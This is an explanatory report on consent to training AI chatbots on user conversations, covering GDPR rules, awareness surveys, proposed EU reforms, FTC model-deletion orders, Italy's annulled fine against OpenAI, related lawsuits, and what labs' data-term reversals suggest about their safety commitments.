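EU law is stricter, since the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The regulation's preamble excludes silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes, so a user who leaves a default-on setting unchanged hasn't consented under the GDPR, even if they fully understood the setting.

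The other conditions still matter, because they help show whether an opt-out is fair where the law doesn't require consent. King and colleagues explain that the US relies on "notice and consent", which leaves consumers to investigate a company's practices and decide whether to use the service.

### Do users know about training?

King and colleagues cite a 2008 study by McDonald and Cranor for the claim that reading privacy policies would take consumers hundreds of hours. Reading one chatbot's policy would take only about 13 minutes, based on the average length Tao and colleagues measured and a speed of 250 words a minute, but that excludes the help pages and rereading everything when it changes. The vocabulary is also confusing. Even King and colleagues, in a footnote, describe Anthropic's change as a move from opt-out to opt-in, when it was the reverse.

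Few users seem to have learned about training some other way. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed people in the UK in June and July 2024. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and found 1,166 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Removing incomplete, rushed and careless responses left 906 people, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT.

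Only 35.8% knew that a provider could use their inputs for training, while 53.8% didn't know whether it could and 10.5% believed it didn't. 14.1% knew they could opt out. Even if everyone who knew about the opt-out also knew about training, about 60% of those who knew about training would not have known they could refuse it.

These users were probably better informed than average, since they used chatbots every week and about 70% had a university degree. But two-thirds used chatbots at work, and some may have had business accounts excluded from training. A few who believed their data wasn't used may therefore have been right. Awareness may also have risen since 2024, particularly among Claude users who saw Anthropic's pop-up.

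The lack of awareness doesn't seem to come from a lack of interest. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey in which 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They rated it more sensitive than email contents but less sensitive than text messages or phone calls. Respondents' concern about how chat data was handled also depended on whether the user had consented.

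Some people learn about training only long after it has begun. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media commentary about AI harms, quotes someone who had "only just found out" that an AI company had been training on a platform's comments and posts for two years. Such comments can't show how common the experience is. But silence is poor evidence of agreement, because for those two years this person would have looked the same in the company's records as a user who approved.

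### Is the choice free, specific and reversible?

Users of the largest chatbots can refuse training with fairly little pressure now that OpenAI and Google have separated it from chat history. Before that, some people who disliked training may have left it on to keep their chats. A user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* describes a similar problem with an email provider, where they had to allow training on all of their emails to get one feature.

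Consent to training is rarely very specific. Someone who leaves "Improve the model for everyone" switched on allows OpenAI to train models that don't exist yet, for uses nobody can list. Anthropic uses one setting for both safety work and general improvement. A company could ask separately about broad purposes, such as detecting abuse or improving coding, even though it can't ask about every training run.

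Some users also struggle with the settings. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), one ChatGPT user complains that OpenAI had renamed the training setting and that none of the guides had been updated. Another says that users "cannot easily opt out". Changing OpenAI's setting takes a few seconds, so the second complaint is probably about finding it.

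Users can only partly reverse their choice later, because existing models keep the effect of old chats. The GDPR allows this kind of limit, since withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. But the limit makes the original choice more important, because users who learn about that choice later can't fully undo its effects.

### What can a participation rate show?

If a company reported that 88% of its users had left training on, that wouldn't show that most of them approved of it.

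Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users object to training and 40% are willing. Only 20% of each group ever act on the setting, and they choose the option they want. The table shows the result for 1,000 users.

| Users whose chats the company may train on | Training on by default | Training off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors | 480 | 0 |
| Willing users | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 880 (88%) | 80 (8%) |

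With training on by default, 20% of the 600 users who object opt out, and the other 480 stay in. With training off by default, 20% of the 400 willing users opt in. Participation among the 1,000 users is 88% in the first case and 8% in the second, although their opinions are the same in both.

More generally, if a share *q* of users object and a share *a* act on the setting, participation is 1 − *aq* when training is on by default and *a*(1 − *q*) when it is off. The difference is 1 − *a*, which doesn't depend on how many people object. In this example it is 80 percentage points because 80% of users never act on the setting.

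Participation rates can still give a minimum for how many users object to training or are willing to allow it. If 12% of users deliberately opt out, at least 12% object, though the true figure could be as high as 100%. If 8% opt in when training is off by default, at least 8% are willing. An opt-out rate of 50% would be especially informative, because half of users would have made the effort to change the default.

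Testing both defaults on randomly chosen groups would reveal more. The 80-point difference in participation would imply that 20% of users act on their preference, and dividing the 12% who opted out by that 20% would give the correct share of objectors, 60%. But this works only if objectors and willing users are equally likely to act. If 30% of objectors acted and only 5% of willing users did, participation would be 82% under the opt-out default and 2% under the opt-in default. The difference would still be 80 points, but the same calculation would give 90% objectors instead of 60%, so the company would do better to ask everyone.

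### Training without consent in Europe

The GDPR doesn't rank consent above its other legal bases, and AI companies in Europe mostly rely on legitimate interests, as Meta did for public posts. To use that basis, a company has to pass a three-step test.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied this test to AI in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), issued in December. A company must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users may qualify, so most chatbot companies should pass this step.

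The company must then show that it needs the data. It fails this test if it could achieve the same purpose just as effectively without personal data or in a less intrusive way. This could be a serious obstacle for a company that wants every user's chats when a smaller, filtered sample would do.

Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. In the case of the tenant with the rent arrears and the operation, the company might get a useful example of letter writing, but the EDPB advises regulators to treat the use of highly private information, including financial data, as possibly having a serious impact. It also advises them to consider how much data the company uses, whether using the data could harm the person, and whether that person could reasonably have expected the training.

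The EDPB says that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean users can reasonably expect it. This makes surveys of awareness legally relevant. If more than half of regular users don't know whether a provider can train on their chats, the provider will find it harder to argue that they expected training. Grosse and Ebert's results come from the UK, which has very similar rules, but a European regulator would want more recent evidence from the provider's own users.

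In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's highest court accepted that a company could have a legitimate interest in using personal data to improve its product. But it doubted that this could outweigh the interests of users, especially children, given the scale of the processing, its impact and the fact that users couldn't reasonably expect it.

An opt-out can help a company pass the balancing step. Under the GDPR's ordinary right to object, people need "grounds relating to their particular situation", and a company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The EDPB suggests offering an unconditional opt-out before processing begins, which goes further than the law requires. ChatGPT's switch is unconditional in that users don't have to explain why they are turning it off. X's setting for Grok, which came after processing had begun, provided much weaker protection.

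A court can therefore allow training without finding that users consented, as the Cologne court did with Meta's plan to train on public posts. The EDPB left each case to national regulators and didn't approve any company's training.

Legitimate interests alone don't cover everything in a chat. The GDPR gives extra protection to health data and other "special categories", and companies generally need a further ground, such as explicit consent, to use them. The tenant's operation would count as health data. Chatbot companies invite people to write about anything, so they can hardly avoid collecting such data.

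### Proposals to ease AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR, which would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. EU lawmakers are considering the proposal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the Commission paired the article with safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

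The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, replied in February 2026. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement explains that they considered a special provision unnecessary because companies could already use legitimate interests in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* adds that the two bodies wanted the provision to refer explicitly to the three-step test if lawmakers kept it.

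The Council, which represents the member states, opposed Article 88c in its draft of April 15, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on October 21, it agreed on a negotiating position that includes a similar provision, now called Article 88bis.

Supporters and critics disagree about how much this would change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) argues that companies would still have to weigh their interests against users', because that is part of the legal basis the article refers to. The campaign group noyb calls the proposal "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text would in effect assume that AI companies' interests come first, and warns that the companies could use decades of old data, including data about people who were never their customers.

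KIberblick's reading better fits the article's reference to the existing legal basis, but noyb has a point about the safeguards. The Council's text refers to the ordinary right to object, which would apply anyway. This seems weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed, so companies might not have to offer every European a switch like ChatGPT's. noyb is less reliable on the vote. It says Germany supported the Council's position, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

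The Council also wants a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets incidentally. According to KIberblick, companies couldn't collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion wasn't technically possible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The exception may not cover the tenant's chat, because a company that trains on millions of personal conversations knows that many will mention health.

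None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl expects that position in February 2027. The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

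### The case for training by default

Companies have some good arguments for turning training on by default. People who opt out still benefit when other users' chats make models better and safer, so a company could argue that everyone should contribute unless they have a reason not to.

The best argument for a default-on setting is that opt-in data could be biased. If only 8% of users opted in, they might be unusually enthusiastic, young or technically skilled, and a model improved with their chats might serve other people less well. A default-on setting includes a much wider range of users, although it leaves out the people who care most about privacy.

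Quantity is less of a problem, since 8% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users would still be over 72 million people. A developer could correct some of the bias by giving more weight to chats from underrepresented groups, or recruiting volunteers from them. Anthropic also developed competitive models for years under its old opt-in rule.

Defenders can also say that users get notice and can refuse easily. That fairly describes Anthropic's compulsory screen, despite the preset switch. It is less convincing for someone who created a ChatGPT account and was never asked about training directly, because that person may not know there is anything to refuse.

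### Better ways to ask

A provider could show every user two equally prominent buttons, "Allow training" and "Don't allow training", with neither preselected. In the example above, everyone would act, so *a* would be 1 and both formulas would give 40%, the true share of willing users.

In practice, the results would be less clear, because some users would press whichever button got them to the chatbot fastest, and the company's wording could influence others. People also get tired of being asked. The Council's proposals for cookie banners would let users refuse with one click and stop websites from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months. Similar rules would suit requests for consent to training, because otherwise a company could keep asking until people gave in.

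Paying users for their data would make the exchange more explicit. A provider might take $3 off the monthly subscription of users who allow training, which would also encourage it to collect only chats worth that much. But a large discount could make the choice less free for people with little money, who would have the strongest reason to accept. Users may also dislike the idea. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* examines whether people would trade personal data for premium or personalised features, and reports general scepticism about such uses of chatbot data.

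Providers could also train on ordinary chats by default but exclude sensitive ones, such as those about health, debt or sexuality, unless the user agreed. OpenAI already keeps ads away from health and politics, so it must have some way of identifying those topics. Detection would still make mistakes. If 100,000 of a million chats were sensitive and the system caught 95% of them, 5,000 would still be used for training. Such filtering would work better as an extra protection than as a replacement for asking users for consent.

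Companies could also explain the choice when users are about to share private information. Someone about to paste in a medical letter has a much better reason to think about training than someone creating an account. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel inside a chatbot. Seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy and become more careful about what they submitted. One had begun removing or faking private details before sending prompts. The study was small and relied on self-reports, and taking part may have made participants more careful anyway.

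A delay between collecting data and training on it would help people who miss the explanation. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period so that people have time to exercise their rights. If a provider waited 60 days and let users withdraw earlier chats during that time, someone who found the opt-out switch in their second month could still keep all their chats out of training.

### Children and other people in the chat

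Even a well-designed choice doesn't work for everyone. King and colleagues argue that training on children's data raises a consent problem because children can't legally consent to it. In the EU, however, the GDPR lets children consent to online services from age 16, or from as young as 13 if a country lowers the limit. Below that age, a parent has to agree.

A teenager who can legally consent may not understand what training involves. Google's opt-in for teenagers is better than a default-on setting, but it still leaves a 14-year-old with a decision that many adults would struggle to make. Excluding teenagers' chats from training, as Microsoft did in 2025, avoids the problem.

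These protections depend on knowing the user's age. When King and colleagues studied Anthropic, it banned users under 18 but didn't verify ages at sign-up, so a 15-year-old who lied about their age would have received the adult default. Microsoft's exclusion didn't cover teenagers who used Copilot without signing in.

Consent is even less useful for people who appear in someone else's chat. Grosse and Ebert give the example of an employee who gives a chatbot a customer support ticket containing the client's name, email address and account identifier. The employee can decide whether to allow training, but the client can't, and probably won't find out that the chat exists. Under the GDPR the client may have a right to object, but they would need to know which company to contact and what to ask it to remove.

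Switching from opt-out to opt-in wouldn't solve this, because the employee can't consent for the client. The provider has to protect the client without being asked. The EDPB suggests masking personal data or replacing it with invented details before training. This suits the case well, because a model can learn to summarise a complaint from text that doesn't identify who made it. If the story itself would still identify someone, as in the midwife's message about Dr Harris, the provider should leave the chat out, even if the user has agreed to training.

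## What have regulators and courts done about broken or unclear data promises?

The FTC has ordered several companies to destroy AI models they built with improperly obtained data, but it doesn't appear to have given such an order to any maker of large language models. In Europe, a court has annulled the only fine over the launch of ChatGPT. Regulators have had more success with temporary measures that took effect before they finished investigating.

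### Model deletion orders

A model deletion order requires a company to delete the data at issue and any models it trained on that data. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) traces these orders to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that the agency accused of harvesting Facebook users' information to target advertisements.

The case against Everalbum is the closest to what chatbot users worry about. Everalbum was a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. According to the FTC, between July 2018 and April 2019 Everalbum told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union had that choice.

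The FTC also alleged that Everalbum extracted millions of face images from users' photos, combined them with publicly available images, and used them to develop face recognition, including services it sold to businesses. The company had promised to delete users' photos when they deactivated their accounts, but allegedly kept them indefinitely.

Everalbum settled in January 2021, so no court ruled on these allegations. The FTC's order, made final that May, required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had derived without users' express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. By then the Ever app was defunct and the company was selling face recognition under the name Paravision, as MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* notes.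 The order therefore affected the company's remaining business, although it left Paravision free to train new models on other photos.

A company ordered to delete models does the deleting itself. A 2022 FTC order required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any "affected work product", meaning models or algorithms developed even partly with the children's data at issue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that the companies then had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, under penalty of perjury. The penalty gives them a strong reason to comply, but they still have to work out for themselves which models the data went into.

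The FTC accused the companies behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, of collecting children's information without their parents' permission. The companies paid $1.5 million. The most severe part of the order required them to delete any models trained on the data. But the FTC hadn't alleged that they trained anything on it, and nobody had identified an affected model, so there may have been no models to delete.

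In the FTC's 2023 case against Amazon, by contrast, training was part of the complaint but model deletion wasn't part of the remedy. Amazon had assured parents that they could delete recordings made by its voice assistant, Alexa. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept transcripts of what children had said even after parents asked for deletion, and used unlawfully retained recordings to improve Alexa. The recordings were useful for this because children's speech differs from adults'.

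Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and stop building or improving its products with recordings covered by deletion requests. The FTC's summary of the order doesn't mention destroying existing models, so Amazon presumably kept whatever Alexa had already learned from the children. *Position* (2026), a paper about unlawfully acquired training data, warns that such remedies let a company turn a violation into "a permanent commercial asset".

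### Why hasn't a chatbot company received one?

Chatbot companies' terms usually allow the training that users object to. Everalbum allegedly acted contrary to what it told users, whereas OpenAI was telling people in early 2023 that it would train on their ChatGPT conversations. To bring a similar case against OpenAI, the FTC would need evidence that it had trained on the chats of people who had opted out, or had broken some other promise. Complaints that ChatGPT's setting switched back on by itself could lead to such evidence, but they fall well short of it.

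Even when a violation is clear, the usual wording of these orders is poorly suited to large models. Wilf-Townsend calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, because it requires a company to destroy a model if any of its training data was unlawful. That was reasonable for a face recognition system built largely from users' photos, but a language model is trained on an enormous range of text, most of which may have nothing to do with the violation.

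Suppose a software fault made a chatbot company ignore 1,000 users' opt-outs, and their chats supplied one in every ten million training examples. Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train. If the company's model cost the same and every example counted equally, the chats would account for $7.80. An order worded like the one against Everalbum would still require the company to destroy the whole model.

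But a penalty of $7.80 wouldn't deter anybody. Wilf-Townsend suggests that courts consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data, along with the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and to other people, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Under that test, the company with the software fault would probably keep its model, while one that had secretly ignored opt-outs might lose it. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, objects that valuing the data could undo one of the remedy's main benefits, which is that a regulator can currently order deletion without calculating the harm.

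Kaminski also discusses legal scholar Christina Lee, who points out that deletion can hurt innocent third parties. Thousands of businesses may have built products on a language model, and all of them would have to replace it because of something its developer did.

A court could look for a less drastic remedy, such as making the developer remove the data's influence from the existing model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing examples from a training dataset from suppressing outputs that resemble someone's personal information. This matters for users who opted out, because a filter might stop a chatbot from repeating the tenant's letter about rent arrears, but the company would still be using a model trained on it.

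A better compromise might be to let the company run the model until a fixed date and require it to leave the data out of the replacement. Developers replace their models regularly, so this would cost much less than destroying the model immediately. The company would still profit from the violation until that date, but a fine could cover that period. Atlassian already promises to retrain affected models when an organisation opts out, although its models may be much smaller than those behind the big chatbots.

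The legal basis for ordering model deletion is also untested. The FTC's orders came from settlements, and Wilf-Townsend found that no court had yet ruled on the remedy. A company whose most valuable product was at stake would have strong reason to contest such an order in court, and the FTC might lose.

### The FTC's recent settlements

The FTC regularly required companies to delete models until 2024, when it included that remedy in orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the software company Avast. It took a much milder approach in its case against the dating site OkCupid on March 30, 2026. That was its first privacy case under Andrew Ferguson based on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices.

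The FTC alleged that in 2014 OkCupid gave Clarifai, an outside AI company that OkCupid's founders had invested in, access to nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share data only with certain partners, or after telling users and letting them opt out. The FTC also accused OkCupid and its affiliate Match of trying to obstruct the investigation.

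The proposed settlement bars both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. It doesn't require them to pay anything or to delete data or models. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, the settlement doesn't require the companies to run a compliance programme or notify users.

Clarifai, which the FTC hadn't accused of wrongdoing, deleted the data anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7 and then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos. OkCupid's users therefore got roughly what a model deletion order would have given them, but more than 11 years late. Clarifai didn't disclose how long it had used the models.

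On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". He also said that "all options are definitely on the table". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) notes that the FTC hadn't required deletion either in a recent $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

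In December 2025 the agency also set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, after concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). Although the case wasn't about users' data, an agency that considered that order too burdensome seems unlikely to make OpenAI or Google destroy a leading model, except perhaps after a deliberate and well-documented violation.

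### Italy's case against OpenAI

Four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On March 20, 2023, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and the Garante issued its emergency order ten days later.

On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make several changes. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, introduced a training opt-out and began checking users' ages, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The opt-out was the new switch in ChatGPT's settings, which people outside Italy also got.

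The formal case took much longer. The Garante brought charges in January 2024, reached its decision on November 2, and announced a fine of €15 million ($15.6 million) on December 20. It found that OpenAI hadn't identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it started, hadn't given people adequate information, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante or carry out a public information campaign required by the April order. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

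OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with its main or only European establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. This didn't apply to OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, because it had no European establishment. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's DPC formally recognised it on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante brought its charges.

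The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that OpenAI had completed before that date, and it sent Ireland the material on the continuing ones. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a case passes to the new lead regulator if the original one hasn't reached a final decision. The Garante had pointed out that the opinion was "mainly" about continuing violations, but the judge replied that this word didn't exclude completed ones.

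The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. It examined only the first of the company's ten grounds of appeal, and it split the legal costs because the questions were new. The annulment leaves the Garante's findings without legal force, but no court has rejected them. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Irish regulator will probably take up the original allegations.

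The one-stop shop is sensible because without it a company could face separate cases over the same conduct in every EU country. Other European regulators had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. But the ruling means a foreign company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office. PPC Land calls this a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement. OpenAI may have had ordinary business reasons for choosing Ireland, but the move saved it €15 million, at least for now.

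There has been even less formal enforcement elsewhere in Europe. Shortly after the Italian fine, a regulator's representative confidently predicted that their own decision on OpenAI was imminent, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's article. By March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

### Can users sue?

Users can sue without waiting for a regulator, but they need to show that the company did something to them in particular. This was the main problem in *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action filed in California on November 11, 2025. According to *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After ‘Secretly’ Turning On Gemini AI* (2025), the plaintiffs accused Google of turning on Gemini by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet and using it to track private communications without users' consent.

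Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on July 7, 2026 for lack of standing, the requirement that plaintiffs in US federal court have suffered a concrete injury. The plaintiffs had listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" reached, but hadn't identified any of their own data that it had accessed or used. Wen (2026), writing on the blog of a law firm that defends technology companies, thinks the reasoning could apply to many other privacy claims about AI.

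The judge also rejected the plaintiffs' request for an order to prevent future harm, partly because they could avoid that harm by turning Gemini off. So an opt-out, which weakens protest, can also protect a company from lawsuits.

The judge didn't decide whether Google had obtained valid consent or used anyone's messages. The judge also let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026). But they would need more specific facts, and Google holds most of the relevant records. Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit can usually demand a company's internal documents only after showing that they have a plausible case, and these plaintiffs may need Google's documents to show that.

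A suit against LinkedIn ended even sooner. In January 2025 a paying customer accused the company of disclosing private messages for AI training. LinkedIn denied it, and the customer withdrew the case later that month. His lawyers said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it hadn't used the messages for training. This was a good outcome if the evidence was sound, but other LinkedIn users had to rely on the lawyers' account of it.

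The proposed class action over Project Lily, filed in September 2026, starts with better evidence because of the leaked documents. The plaintiffs may still struggle to prove that a contractor read their own chats, because the prompts don't have usernames. OpenAI could also point to its warnings about human review and to the arbitration clause in its terms. *Thele* took about eight months to reach its first major ruling, and at that pace the Project Lily case would get one around May 2027.

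Authors have had more success suing over AI training. Under a settlement proposed in 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and delete books it had obtained from two pirated libraries (Andrews, *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*). The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, so the dispute was about the pirated copies, and Anthropic didn't have to destroy Claude.

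Authors could also search the pirated libraries for their books, whereas ChatGPT users have no list of the conversations OpenAI has used for training. Copyright law also lets courts award damages within a set range for each work, without proof of the author's financial losses.

Regulators can get around some of these problems because they can demand documents before filing a case. When OkCupid resisted such a demand, the FTC went to court and forced it to hand over the information. Regulators that choose to investigate are therefore much better placed than users to discover whether a company has ignored an opt-out.

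### Delays and penalties

The table compares how long the main cases took. The starting point is when the conduct began, except where it says otherwise.

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | September 2017, when training began | Final order, May 2021 | 3 years 8 months | None |
| WW and Kurbo | 2014 | Court-approved order, March 2022 | About 8 years | $1.5 million |
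| Amazon Alexa | 2019, when privacy groups complained | Court order, July 2023 | About 4 years | $25 million |
| OkCupid | 2014 | Proposed settlement, March 2026 | More than 11 years | None |
| ChatGPT in Italy: block | November 2022 | Emergency order, March 2023 | 4 months | None |
| ChatGPT in Italy: fine | November 2022 | Decision, November 2024; annulled March 2026 | Nearly 2 years | €15 million, annulled |

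Anthropic said in 2025 that its latest models had taken 18 to 24 months to develop. At that pace, a chatbot company could have developed a model, and perhaps begun selling its successor, in the time the FTC took to finish the Everalbum case. OpenAI had released GPT-4 and GPT-4o by the time the Garante fined it over ChatGPT's launch.

The penalties were also small relative to the companies' sales. Amazon's $25 million penalty equaled roughly 26 minutes of its 2022 sales, which were about $514 billion. The Italian fine equaled about a day and a half of OpenAI's reported 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the relevant period. That is fair for Italy alone, but OpenAI could use what it learned from Italians' data in products it sold everywhere. The fine was also only about a fifth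 of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

In the US, a first broken promise may not lead to a fine. According to The Next Web, the FTC couldn't fine OkCupid because it lacks the power to do so for this type of violation. WW and Amazon paid because their cases also involved a children's privacy law that allows penalties. Once a company is under an FTC order, further violations can bring fines, which in 2021 were capped at $43,280 per violation. The total could grow quickly for a company with millions of users.

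The Italian block was much more effective than the fine because OpenAI couldn't treat it as a business expense. OpenAI risked losing all its users in Italy until it satisfied the Garante, and other regulators were starting to investigate too. Ireland's urgent court application against X and the injunctions against Meta's business terms also got results within weeks or months, before any final decision.

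Emergency measures are a poor way to settle difficult questions, such as whether a company can rely on legitimate interests to train on chats, because a regulator has to act on limited evidence. It may block a service that turns out to be lawful, and people who depend on that service lose access. But even under the Rome court's reading of the law, the GDPR still lets national regulators take urgent temporary measures when another country's regulator is in charge.

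They also do little about training that has already happened. OpenAI's April 2023 changes didn't include withdrawing the models it had already trained, even any trained on Italians' conversations from ChatGPT's first four months.

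## What does this record imply for trusting AI labs' other commitments?

AI companies also promise safety measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release or letting outsiders inspect their work. The history of their data terms gives some reason to expect these promises to weaken when keeping them becomes expensive. But the companies' record on safety promises is better evidence, and that record is mixed.

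### From data terms to safety promises

The argument for generalising from data-use terms to other commitments is that the same companies make both and can usually change both on their own. Anthropic decided in 2025 to train on consumers' chats by default, and it also decides what goes into its safety policy. If its managers gave up one promise because it had become a commercial disadvantage, they may give up others for the same reason.

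The timing of the changes supports this. Anthropic gave up its opt-in rule when competitors were already using chats to improve their models. It withdrew zero data retention from its most capable models once it judged that the arrangement made some attacks too hard to detect. Both promises had become harder to keep. Safety promises matter most in that situation, since a company hardly needs a written policy to take precautions that don't disadvantage it.

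Amending a promise openly is different from breaking it. A shop that ends its price guarantee with a month's notice hasn't cheated the people who bought under it. Providers publish and date their data terms, and Anthropic told users about its 2025 change to them weeks in advance.

This defence works less well for safety promises. A Claude user who disliked the new terms could opt out or leave, but people at risk from a dangerous model have no such choice. A promise to stop building such a model gives them little protection if the company can withdraw it, with proper notice, just before it would have to stop.

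Safety promises may also have more support inside the companies. A model that helped someone attack a hospital's computers could cost its developer far more than the safeguards would have, and some employees work on preventing such attacks. Outsiders can't easily tell how much influence those employees have. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

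Privacy and safety can conflict, too. One of Anthropic's safety goals was to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) announced on April 2 that it had met this goal, about two months before it restricted zero data retention in June. Anthropic may therefore have weakened a privacy promise partly because it was carrying out a safety one, so the June change is probably not a sign that it neglects safety.

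### How much should one reversal change your mind?

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a rough answer. Suppose some companies are steadfast and usually keep their promises even when doing so becomes difficult, while others are fair-weather and mostly keep the promises that are easy to keep. Suppose also that, under commercial pressure, 20% of steadfast companies and 60% of fair-weather companies would reverse a promise about data. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

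Suppose 100 fair-weather companies and 100 steadfast ones come under pressure, and 60 of the fair-weather companies and 20 of the steadfast ones break their promise. If all you know about a company is that it broke its promise, the probability that it is a fair-weather company is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

That result is about data promises. Let *s* be the probability that a company has the same attitude to safety promises as to data promises. Otherwise, its attitude to safety is unrelated, and the probability that it is fair-weather about safety stays at 50%. The overall probability that it is fair-weather about safety is therefore 0.75*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*), or 0.5 + 0.25*s*.

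| Probability that one attitude covers both (*s*) | Fair-weather about safety | Would drop a costly safety promise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 55% | 42% |
| 0% | 50% | 40% |

The last column applies the same 60% and 20% rates to safety promises. Before the reversal, the chance that the company would drop a costly safety promise was 40%. Even if the two kinds of promise are completely alike, the reversal raises that chance only to 50%, because a steadfast company could also have made the reversal, and even a fair-weather company keeps some of its costly promises.

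The kind of reversal also matters. Even a steadfast company might make a change that it announces in advance and lets users refuse. If a fair-weather company were only 1.5 times as likely to do so, seeing such a change would raise the probability that a company is fair-weather from 50% to 60%. Secretly training on the chats of people who had opted out would be much stronger evidence. If a fair-weather company were ten times as likely to do that, the probability would rise from 50% to 91%.

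Unchanged terms can also be weak evidence that a lab will keep its other commitments. OpenAI has trained on ChatGPT conversations by default since the beginning, so it gave up no data by keeping that default, and a company that keeps its commitments only when convenient would have done the same. Promises to business customers have held, but those customers can sue or leave, so even such a company would have good reason to keep them.

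### The White House pledges

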